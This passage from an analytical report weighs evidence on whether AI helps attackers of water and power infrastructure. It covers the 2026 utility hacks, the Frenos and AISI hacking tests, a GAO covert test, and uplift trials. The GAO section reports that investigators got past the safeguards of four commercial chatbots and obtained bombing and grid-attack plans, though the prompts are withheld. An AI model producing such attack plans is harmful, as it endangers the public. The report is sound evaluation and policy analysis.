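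AI-generated code also doesn't show that the attackers needed AI. The finished script could look much the same whether an experienced programmer used a model to save an afternoon's work or a beginner used it to write something they couldn't have written alone.

The known facts also don't tie the scripts to the disrupted water utilities. In its notice on the water attacks, the FBI said it had seen that activity only on controllers from a different manufacturer than the one in the August advisory. The notice covered only incidents the FBI knew about at the time, so later ones could have involved other equipment. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, said there was no evidence that the water attacks had used AI, but it appeared two days before the advisory.

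The same group may have carried out both activities, using old methods where they still worked and AI to prepare for harder targets. That would be a reason to worry about the next campaign, but it would not mean AI caused the July boil-water notices.

### The British power plant

On 22 August, the *Telegraph* reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. Sabin (2026) relayed the report in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* and noted that the shutdown came around the time the American water attacks began. If the account is right, hackers in another country stopped a power station for about as long as the Moore County outage lasted.

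Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security firm, told Sabin that the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were not publicly known. A small plant that runs only at times of high demand would be a very different target from a large one that runs all year. It is also unclear whether the hackers stopped the plant or its operator shut it down as a precaution. Mueller had only "medium confidence" that the same attackers were responsible for the British and American incidents.

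According to the *Telegraph*, the attack had no effect on Britain's wider power supply. By the measure used here, it did no harm, and neither did the sabotage that took five German generating units offline in September. The reported facts don't include any use of AI. The case is a reason to take attacks on power plants seriously, but so far it adds nothing to the evidence on how much AI helps attackers.

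### Who was behind the attacks

Suspicion fell on Iran almost immediately. The United States and Iran were at war in 2026, and the US government had already linked Iran to attacks on water utilities. In April, the EPA and other agencies attributed earlier activity to attackers affiliated with Iran. Another warning about such groups came on 22 July, days before the first reports from Minnesota.

Direct evidence of Iranian involvement in the Minnesota attacks took longer to appear. On 31 July, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but presented no such evidence. As of 4 August, the federal government had still not confirmed the source. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that the attacks appeared to be "a shot across the bow from Iran". By 18 August, *Mapping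 Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) treated the attacks as Iranian and described them as months in the making.

*Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, December 2026) attributed the earlier attacks on American water utilities to CyberAv3ngers, a group that government and private experts have linked to Iran. It also reported that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks had found a new campaign by the group against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. The hackers had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety. Safety systems stop equipment before it becomes dangerous, so sabotaging them could do more harm than the attacks in July.

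An Iranian group is therefore the most likely culprit, though this attribution relies on judgements by officials and security companies that no court has tested. If the attribution is right, the attackers had state backing and were not low-resource. A group with a sponsor can pay specialists, buy equipment to practise on and spend months preparing. If its members work from abroad, they also face little risk from informants like those who exposed the Baltimore and Nashville plots.

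The campaign still helps show how much expertise such an attack takes. A state-linked group may use simple methods because they are enough, in which case people without state backing could use them too. Fortune reported that a "hacktivist", or politically motivated hacker, with links to Russia tried to disrupt several Texas utilities in early 2024. But the Iranian group's use of AI doesn't show that beginners could do the same, because a tool that saves experts time may be useless to people who can't tell when its output is wrong.

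### Did AI or neglected equipment matter more?

Experts told Sabin that AI was reducing the time and knowledge hackers needed to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but was not fundamentally changing how they break into utilities. Mueller said that in the past, attackers might have had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before they could attack it successfully.

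John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, similarly argues in the CBINEWS article that industrial systems used to be partly safe because so few people understood them, but that an attacker can now have an AI agent learn about them. He expects this to give groups a tier below the leading states a capability that only those states once had. Most such groups would still be better equipped than a lone attacker.

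Anthropic reports that researchers at PNNL, an American national laboratory, had Anthropic's Claude reconstruct attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. PNNL estimated that this took three hours, compared with several weeks without Claude. The researchers were specialists who had built software to help Claude with the task, and they controlled the test system. Their time saving is closer to what an expert team could expect than to what a novice would get.

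Saving time may still matter more to small attackers than to large ones. Suppose preparation takes 120 working hours without AI and three with it. A team that reuses its preparation against 100 utilities saves a little over an hour per target, while a lone attacker with one target saves nearly three working weeks, which could decide whether they try. This assumes that the lone attacker gets the full benefit, which the PNNL test does not show.

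The opposing view is that the equipment was so badly protected that hackers hardly needed AI's help. Most of the utilities attacked in July were small, and their controllers were connected to the internet with little protection. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, blames 40 or 50 years of deferred maintenance. CISA mainly advised utilities to disconnect their controllers from the public internet as soon as possible. It added that hackers were targeting utilities of all sizes, and that even those with mature security should check their outside connections.

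Neglect explains the July attacks better than AI does. Disconnecting the controllers would have stopped the attackers with or without AI, while nobody has shown that taking AI away from them would have prevented any of the attacks. But the equipment had been exposed for years, so exposure alone cannot explain why so many attacks came in one summer. The war with Iran is an obvious reason for the timing. AI may be another if it let the same number of people prepare more attacks, though no public evidence shows that it did.

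Inglis made another point that partly reconciles the two views. He said the hackers exploited flaws that people had known about for years but left alone because they seemed minor and were not easy to exploit. Utilities with small budgets could reasonably leave such flaws unfixed while few people were able to exploit them. If AI makes them easy to exploit, utilities will have to fix them.

### The Frenos tests

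In October 2026, the security company Frenos published tests of how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the company tested ten models in nearly 17,000 trials. In 2,520 of these, a model received information about potential targets and had to write a complete plan for achieving a specific objective. Frenos did not name the models.

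| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made about 250, enough to rule out luck as the cause of such wide gaps. Unexpectedly, three models that Frenos counted among the most advanced did worse than the best foreign open-weight model. They may have refused some requests, in which case their safeguards worked and their scores are a poor measure of their ability. They may also have been worse at this kind of task. Outsiders can't check either explanation or repeat the tests without knowing which models Frenos used.

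The results could also understate what AI can do. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said the researchers had guided the models with a relatively simple setup, and that better tools might have improved the models' scores.

Frenos sells security products and gains customers when utilities worry about AI, which is a reason to want an independent test of its numbers. The published figures do not measure uplift, because they include no comparison with people working without AI. The researchers also gave the models their target information, so the tests left out some of the work a real attacker would have to do.

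An attacker with a plan still needs access to the utility's network, and the real equipment may differ from its description. But Sabin notes that industrial control systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might disrupt service. A novice with a flawed plan could therefore cause an outage, which might be enough if they wanted disruption rather than a particular result.

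### AI on simulated networks

An AI agent can do much of the work of a hack, unlike that of a physical attack on a substation. According to CBINEWS, attackers used an open-source AI agent in July to break into government systems and at least seven energy companies, where they stole data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI agents' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks.

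One cyber range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so the test provided little evidence of how it would have handled the industrial controls. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model had become the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

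Those networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI has since built a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. Despite its name, Zero Energy represents a company network, and the published descriptions do not mention industrial controls.

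| Range | What it simulates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, undefended company network | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, undefended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small, undefended industrial network | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Well-protected company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
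| Zero Energy | Well-protected company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Well-protected company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with a security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing to get through it, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

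A low-resource attacker could evidently afford to use such a model. Other test conditions were more favourable to the model than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what the public version will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

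The ranges' lack of defenders is an important difference from a large power company, whose staff might notice an intruder and cut off access. It matters less for a town of 1,700 people, which is unlikely to have anyone watching its network at night. A small water utility may have more in common with the undefended ranges than with Zero Energy. However, a test of network access doesn't account for the town's water tower or its staff, who can open valves by hand.

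An earlier version of Mythos Preview failed in the office computing section of Cooling Tower, so general progress in hacking should also help models with industrial networks. The models that solved Zero Energy would probably do well there. Still, completing a range of that size falls far short of the $100 billion grid attack that GovAI considered.

How soon low-resource attackers get this ability without safeguards depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four or five months earlier on a set of short tasks. The lag had shrunk since 2025. It may be longer for extended attacks on whole networks, and the best open-weight model in the Frenos tests was far behind the leaders. But if the lag on Zero Energy were similar to the one AISI measured, an open-weight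 model could solve it during 2027.

### Protecting small utilities

AI's hacking ability has been growing far faster than most utilities can replace equipment. In February 2026, AISI measured hacking tasks by how long they take human experts, and estimated that the length of task models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase per year. Later models exceeded the trend. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sabin that attackers would always have the advantage while defence depended on "bureaucratic budget cycles and multiyear legislative processes".

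Under President Biden, the EPA told water utilities to take basic cybersecurity measures, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind. Many of the country's public water systems still lack defences, according to experts in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

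Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wants Congress to restore the agency's lost staff and put at least $3 billion into cybersecurity grants for state and local governments. Some of the grant money would replace ageing controls at water facilities and help them operate by hand when digital systems fail. Even if all $3 billion went to public water systems, each would get about $20,000, which would not pay for a security team. But many improvements cost much less. The EPA says they often involve changing procedures instead of buying expensive equipment, so utilities with few technical resources can make them.

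## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

The Frenos and AISI tests were about hacking. The most direct public evidence on AI help with planning physical attacks on the grid comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO investigators obtained attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the four plans were for attacks on the grid, and GAO judged all four feasible. GAO dated its report 16 October 2026 and released it publicly on 18 November.

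FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO tested the four chatbots without their developers' knowledge. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. The tests were unusual work for GAO, which mostly reviews government programmes.

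### How the test worked

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned each of the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026 to one scenario, and investigators ran each chatbot through its scenario once. GAO's results label the chatbots Platforms A to D without revealing which product is which. Platforms A and B produced the bombing plans, and C and D produced the grid plans.

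Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that the investigators posed as ordinary users. Brinsa (2026) adds in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's analysis of the report, that they posed as people who knew little about AI. GAO had decided in advance to end each test once the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four tests ended in less than 12 working hours.

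The requests triggered every chatbot's safeguards, and the investigators then bypassed them. GAO kept its prompts and the most dangerous parts of the answers out of the report.

GAO stopped the test once something potentially feasible appeared, so "under 12 hours" is the time to that point and excludes the checking GAO did afterwards. An attacker could skip the checks, at the risk of acting on a mistake. An attacker could also have kept going after GAO stopped, so the test doesn't show the best plan these chatbots could have produced.

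### How GAO judged the plans feasible

The investigators relied on research, surveillance and interviews, and did not build a device or attack anything. They worked out with experts which parts of the plans they could safely check. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of these experts was the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. GAO consulted a director at an association of electric companies about the grid. Investigators also visited places named in the plans. Brinsa notes that GAO acknowledged it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

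GAO considered a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", as quoted in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Whether the attack would succeed also depends on things such as the weather and the police.

*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one chatbot's map had roads in the wrong places, and that a site visit showed another plan would be harder to carry out than it appeared. GAO still counted both plans as viable, which is fair if an attacker would notice the problem and adapt. An attacker who visits the site in advance probably would, but somebody might notice them there. An attacker who stays away to avoid being noticed may not discover the error until the day of the attack.

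GAO's definition of a viable plan doesn't consider how many customers would lose power or for how long, which matters most for the grid plans. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said experts had confirmed that the attacks would have an impact on the grid. The Metcalf attack also had an impact on the grid, but it barely affected the power supply. A plan can therefore meet GAO's definition even if nearly everyone would still have electricity.

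GAO concluded that malicious actors who carried out the plans could have caused "grave harm to the security and economy of the country". That may be true of a bombing that kills many people, but for an attack on the grid it goes well beyond what the checks support. At the rate implied by GovAI's scenario, the Moore County outage cost at most about $50 million. It was a disaster for the county but would have had no noticeable effect on the national economy.

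### Hours instead of weeks or months

GAO's most important claim about uplift is that the chatbots turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO largely agrees with the sceptics, who say that attackers could always find the facts. But the sceptics' argument overlooks the benefit of having a chatbot put those facts together, because facts scattered over hundreds of pages are of little use to someone who can't do that themselves.

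The "hours" figure comes from the test, but the "weeks or months" figure cannot, because investigators used a chatbot in all four runs and nobody attempted the same task without one. GAO's summary makes the claim without giving a source for the longer figure. That figure is not a measurement, though it may be an expert's sensible estimate.

The companies' main objection was that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). They are right that the test cannot measure uplift without one, because GAO's results would look the same whether the investigators would have succeeded with a search engine nearly always or hardly ever.

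But the objection doesn't settle whether a search engine would have done as well, and the companies have an obvious interest in the answer.

Even taken at face value, "weeks or months" covers a wide range. Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, so a plan in 12 hours would be about seven times as fast. Three months of full-time work is roughly 500 hours, which would make it about forty times as fast. The comparison may also mix two kinds of time, since GAO's stopping rule counted working hours, whereas "weeks or months" sounds like calendar time. Someone with a job who spent an hour on the task each evening would take nearly two weeks to put in 12 hours, even with a chatbot.

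GAO could have arranged a comparison without much difficulty. A second team of investigators could have worked on the grid scenario with a search engine, under the same limit of 24 working hours, and the same experts could have judged both sets of plans without knowing which team had produced them. If the second team had also finished within a day and a half, the result would have seriously undermined the claim. If it had run out of time, GAO could have said that the chatbots at least halved the work. Researchers have run trials with control groups on other dangerous tasks.

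If the claim is roughly correct, its effect on risk depends on how much of a plot's time goes to planning. Skyler Philippi spent part of the months before his arrest in Nashville looking for explosives, which a chatbot could not have supplied. If planning takes four weeks of a sixteen-week plot, cutting it to a day would shorten the plot by about a quarter. An informant would then have somewhat less time to hear of the plot, and the plotter would have less time to reconsider.

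The larger effect could be on people who currently never get as far as a plot. Someone who is angry for a weekend will probably not do a month of research, but might do a day's. Such people would add to the number of attempts, but GAO's test did not measure how many there are.

### Professional investigators and untrained attackers

Professional investigators conducted the test, so it does not establish either of two claims about what other people could do with AI. Hassan said that a terrorist can log on to an AI platform and leave with "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. GAO's report similarly says that AI helps less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. The investigators' cover identities changed what a chatbot could infer about them, but they still had their professional knowledge.

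Investigators question people professionally, so they can usually tell when an answer is vague or incomplete. GAO's investigators also had salaries, colleagues, and experts to consult when they were unsure. A novice might accept a poor plan or stop at the first refusal. GAO partly acknowledges this, saying that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Some of the differences favour attackers. Some extremists spend far more time with chatbots than a government auditor does, and a determined one would not stop after 24 working hours. Many people who would struggle to plan an attack are quite good at getting software to do what they want. Untrained attackers could therefore succeed about as often as GAO's staff, or far less often.

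Even the investigators' success rate is uncertain. Walsh said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample". If the true chance of success were 47% per run, four successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the result is compatible with any true rate from about 47% to 100%. For the grid scenario alone, with two successes in two runs, the lower limit falls to about 22%. These calculations assume that the runs were independent, but the same agency ran all of them, and anything investigators learned in one could have helped in the next. That makes the four results weaker evidence than four independent ones.

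One run per chatbot is also too few to rank the products. Random assignment removes bias in large experiments because differences between the subjects tend to average out, but two chatbots per scenario are not enough for that. If Platform C had produced a worse plan than Platform A, the reason could have been the chatbot, the scenario or luck. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the comparison between the models, according to FedScoop. GAO withheld the chatbots' names, which at least prevents readers from ranking the products by name.

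These limitations don't weaken the finding that the safeguards of all four services could fail, because one success against each is enough to show that. The test is good evidence that a capable person could get a plan from these services in spring 2026, but poor evidence of how often an untrained person would. It also can't show how much a chatbot would help an untrained person.

### The companies' other objections

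All four companies responded in writing. They generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes, or that technology can't stop every harmful use, but they disputed different points.

| Company | Chatbot | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Accepts that a determined tester can get harmful content, but says it cannot verify GAO's findings |
| Google | Gemini | GAO tested earlier models |
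| OpenAI | ChatGPT | GAO tested an older version; 3 of 325 answers fell short of current policy |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | GAO used a type of account that the company considers lower-risk |

OpenAI's figure comes from the company's own review, and Brinsa takes it from OpenAI's letter to GAO. Walsh said that one company, which he did not name, had reviewed more than 300 prompts. It classed about a third of the answers as harmless, a third as refusals and a third as steering the user towards something less dangerous. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards".

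OpenAI's count and GAO's result can both be correct because they measure different things. OpenAI counted three failures in 325 answers, which is less than 1%, but a person who wants an attack plan can ignore the other 322. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being a failure, a user who received 325 answers would see at least one failure about 96% of the time. Judging the danger to the public requires knowing the share of attempts that end with a workable plan, which OpenAI's count does not provide. A company that grades its own answers by its own policy may also be more lenient than an outside expert.

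Anthropic's complaint that it cannot verify the findings has some merit. Outsiders can't check them either, because GAO published neither its prompts nor the dangerous answers. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, but this may not contradict Anthropic, since a summary of the findings might not be enough to verify them. GAO had good reason to keep the material from the public, but it could address the complaint by letting a few independent experts examine the full record.

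The companies also say that their products have improved since the spring, which is plausible, since they update them often. A newer model may refuse more reliably, but it may also write a better plan when it does not refuse, so it is not necessarily safer. In June, Anthropic said that every safeguard the industry uses is vulnerable, a statement GAO cites in its report. Repeating the test on current models would settle the matter, and Brinsa points out that the companies' promises are no substitute for doing so.

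Walsh replied publicly to the companies that the safeguards had not worked in this case, because the investigators had obtained the harmful information they were after. He accepted the companies' assurance that they take the problem seriously and are researching it, but said the technology could be dangerous in its current state and that its misuse was a growing risk. It is hard to dispute that the safeguards failed here, but a single round of tests cannot show whether the risk is growing. To find that out, GAO would need to repeat the test, ideally every year.

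### The response in Congress

GAO made no recommendations, so the proposals that followed the report are Hassan's own. She is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in January 2027, after the Democrats won control of both chambers. Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will be about the risks of AI and ways to make it safer. Hassan says that if Congress does nothing, a major attack planned with AI is a question of "when — not if". That is almost certainly true over a long enough period, as it would be of any widely used tool, but it does not show that the attack would have failed without AI.

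According to Raw Story, she wants to block the release of models that lack adequate safeguards, require AI companies to report illegal activity to the police, and create an ongoing process for updating protections. She argues that legislation is needed because the companies are under heavy competitive pressure to release their models. A company that delays a launch to improve its safeguards may lose customers to one that does not, and a rule binding all companies removes that disadvantage.

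The hard part of the release rule is defining "adequate". If a model failed whenever a skilled tester could extract one feasible plan, all four services would have failed in spring 2026, and Anthropic's account of the industry's safeguards makes it doubtful that any current service would pass. A workable rule would probably cap testers' success rate or set a minimum for the effort they need. Regulators would then have to run many tests per model, with amateurs as well as professionals. They would also have to address a version of the companies' objection by deciding whether to count information that a search engine provides just as easily.

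A duty to report would address a different part of the risk by making it harder to prepare an attack unnoticed. Informants stopped the Baltimore and Nashville plots at that stage. GAO's test gives one reason for such a duty, because one company suspended the investigators' account only after they had the information. Real plotters would still have had the plan after losing their subscription, and without a report the police might have known nothing about it.

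Such a duty could do more harm than good, depending on its details. Asking how a substation works is legal, and students, engineers and novelists all do it. If the law punished companies for missing a plotter but not for reporting an innocent customer, they would report far too many people, and investigators would have to sort through all the reports. A duty limited to users who state an intention to hurt people or damage a facility would produce fewer and better reports, but it would miss plotters who keep their purpose to themselves, as GAO's investigators did.

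Reporting and suspension also work only if the company can see what its users ask. The companies running the four services GAO tested can, but developers of open-weight models generally cannot, and some plotters would presumably switch to those models if commercial chatbots became much stricter. A rule on release could in principle cover open-weight models too, and it would matter more for them because a developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it.

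Members of both parties have shown interest in the subject. Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 August Pfluger, a Texas Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, asked GAO to assess how malicious actors use AI. He wrote that the challenges of countering such threats "are not well understood". His request concerns what attackers actually do with chatbots, whereas Hassan's led GAO to test what chatbots would provide. A good answer to Pfluger's request would help lawmakers judge how much weight the spring test deserves.

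## Trials that compare people with and without AI

GAO's test had no comparison group. Uplift trials do, but no public one appears to have measured how much AI helps people carry out physical attacks on a power grid or a water utility. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials. The interviews covered 16 trials, six of them in biology. The other subjects named include cybersecurity and medicine but not infrastructure. Three of the trials will probably stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons, so a confidential trial on infrastructure may exist.

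The published trials in biology and cybersecurity show how much AI helps untrained people with difficult and sometimes dangerous tasks. They are evidence about attacks on critical infrastructure only by analogy, because attacking a substation differs from working in a laboratory.

### How an uplift trial works

In these trials, the organisers divide participants at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI as well as ordinary sources such as search engines, while the other can use only the ordinary sources. Experts then score the results without knowing who had access to AI, because a grader who expects AI to help might mark those answers more generously.

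A difference between the groups is hard to interpret without random assignment. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which 120 teams running AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The teams chose whether to compete with AI, so the AI teams may have been better hackers to begin with.

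A small trial can easily miss a real effect. If 40% of people produced a workable plan without AI and 60% did so with it, a trial would need about 95 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rates were 5% and 10%, it would need about 430 per group. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median total sample of 110 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of a false alarm for new claims, which would raise the number needed in the first example to about 160 per group.

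The choice of participants and the time limit also affect the result. Experts may not need the help, and complete beginners may use it badly. A short time limit tends to favour the group with AI because it rewards speed, while a long one gives the group without AI time to catch up. The long limit is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do, and the short one to what someone who would give up within days could do.

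Keeping AI away from the comparison group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may consult a chatbot at home after the day's session or share notes with the other group. *Cyborg evals*, an online essay, cites a survey by the evaluation organisation METR in which 30% to 50% of software developers had held back some tasks from a trial because they did not want to do them without AI. The essay proposes comparing people who use current AI with people who use the next generation. That would be easier to organise, but the baseline would change with each generation, so the comparison could not show how much AI has added in total.

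### RAND's 2024 study of attack planning

The best-known early trial is now mainly of historical interest. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

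Experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan in the main comparison scored in the satisfactory range.

The study had only 12 teams, so its results are compatible with the chatbots having any effect from lowering scores by about 1.2 points to raising them by about 0.8. It therefore did not establish that the chatbots were useless. Walsh (2024) argued that this study and another early experiment had too many limitations to be conclusive.

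Results from three extra teams, all with chatbots, suggest that a team's members mattered more than the AI. Two teams that knew little about biology or chatbots scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest results. A third, whose members were highly experienced with chatbots, scored 5.24, the highest result, but Mouton and colleagues credit that mainly to the team's diligent reading of scientific papers. Fewer experts also graded this team's plan, and they did not hold the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.

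*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which RAND published later, is less reassuring about newer models, but it is an expert commentary and does not repeat the trial.

### Novices on written tasks

Newer models can help novices a great deal with on-screen questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The paper reports an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but accuracy itself rose somewhat less than fourfold.

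The trial was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between using AI and working without it. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, but the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices evidently did not use them to full effect.

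AI made no clear difference on the one task where the organisers gave everyone the key scientific paper. The average score was 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants could simply read the paper instead of searching for information, although a mistake in the participants' instructions makes this comparison less reliable. If they are right, a chatbot may give little extra help to an extremist who already has a usable guide from an online forum.

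The trial closest to attack planning gave weaker results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with limited relevant education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group used an unreleased AI model, another worked without it, and a third wrote plans without it and then used it to revise them. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon.

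The team defined "material uplift" in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure, for both new and revised plans. Only one of the four domains met this threshold. After changes to the model's training and filters, the result of a repeat test no longer met it.

Experts also rated the quality of the model's instructions, judging 19% to 69% of its conversations to be expert-level or better, depending on the domain. Yet three domains showed no material uplift. Good answers therefore don't reliably lead users to better plans, which is a reason for caution about tests that score only the AI's output, such as those by Frenos.

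### Novices in the laboratory

Hands-on trials have found smaller or less certain effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done the kind of laboratory work being tested. Three of the five who had ChatGPT finished a three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

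After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished, so the gap between the groups had halved. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which also makes the groups harder to compare. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of the chatbot had repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked on five laboratory tasks that modelled a sensitive procedure. Half had AI with some of its safeguards switched off. Participants received no instructions, and helpers mixed the two groups' samples before other staff tested them.

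Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A later, more informative analysis combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest decrease in the chance of success and a large increase. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the organisers tracked.

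Both the participants with AI and those without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues think a demonstration may teach manual skills better than text does. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Novices as hackers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with AI. Almost no one completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the trial's estimates of how much AI helped were not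 statistically significant.

Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. It could raise the number of attempts, a term in the risk formula that the other trials hardly address, because a person who gets through the confusing first hour may go on to try an attack they would otherwise have abandoned.

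Safeguards slowed some people down. Half of the participants with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. But in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants with AI reported no difficulty with safeguards. The two trials used different tasks and ways of counting, so the gap may have little to do with the models.

### Should the gap hold for infrastructure?

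| Trial | Task | People | Difference with AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Written attack plans | 36, in 12 teams | 0.22 points lower out of 9 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written and on-screen biology | 57 | Accuracy about 17% instead of 5% | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written attack plans | 527 | Material uplift in one domain of four | Yes, in that domain |
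| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory work | 10 | 3 of 5 finished at first attempt instead of 1 of 5 | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 153 | 5.2% finished instead of 6.6% | No |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Simulated hacking | 157 | Novices 18 points higher on the easiest attack | Mostly no |

AI gave the largest clear gain in answering questions and helped much less with hands-on tasks. Differences in the trials' models, participants and scoring could also explain this gap. Written attack plans don't fit the pattern neatly, since AI materially improved them in only one of the four domains that Gupta and colleagues tested.

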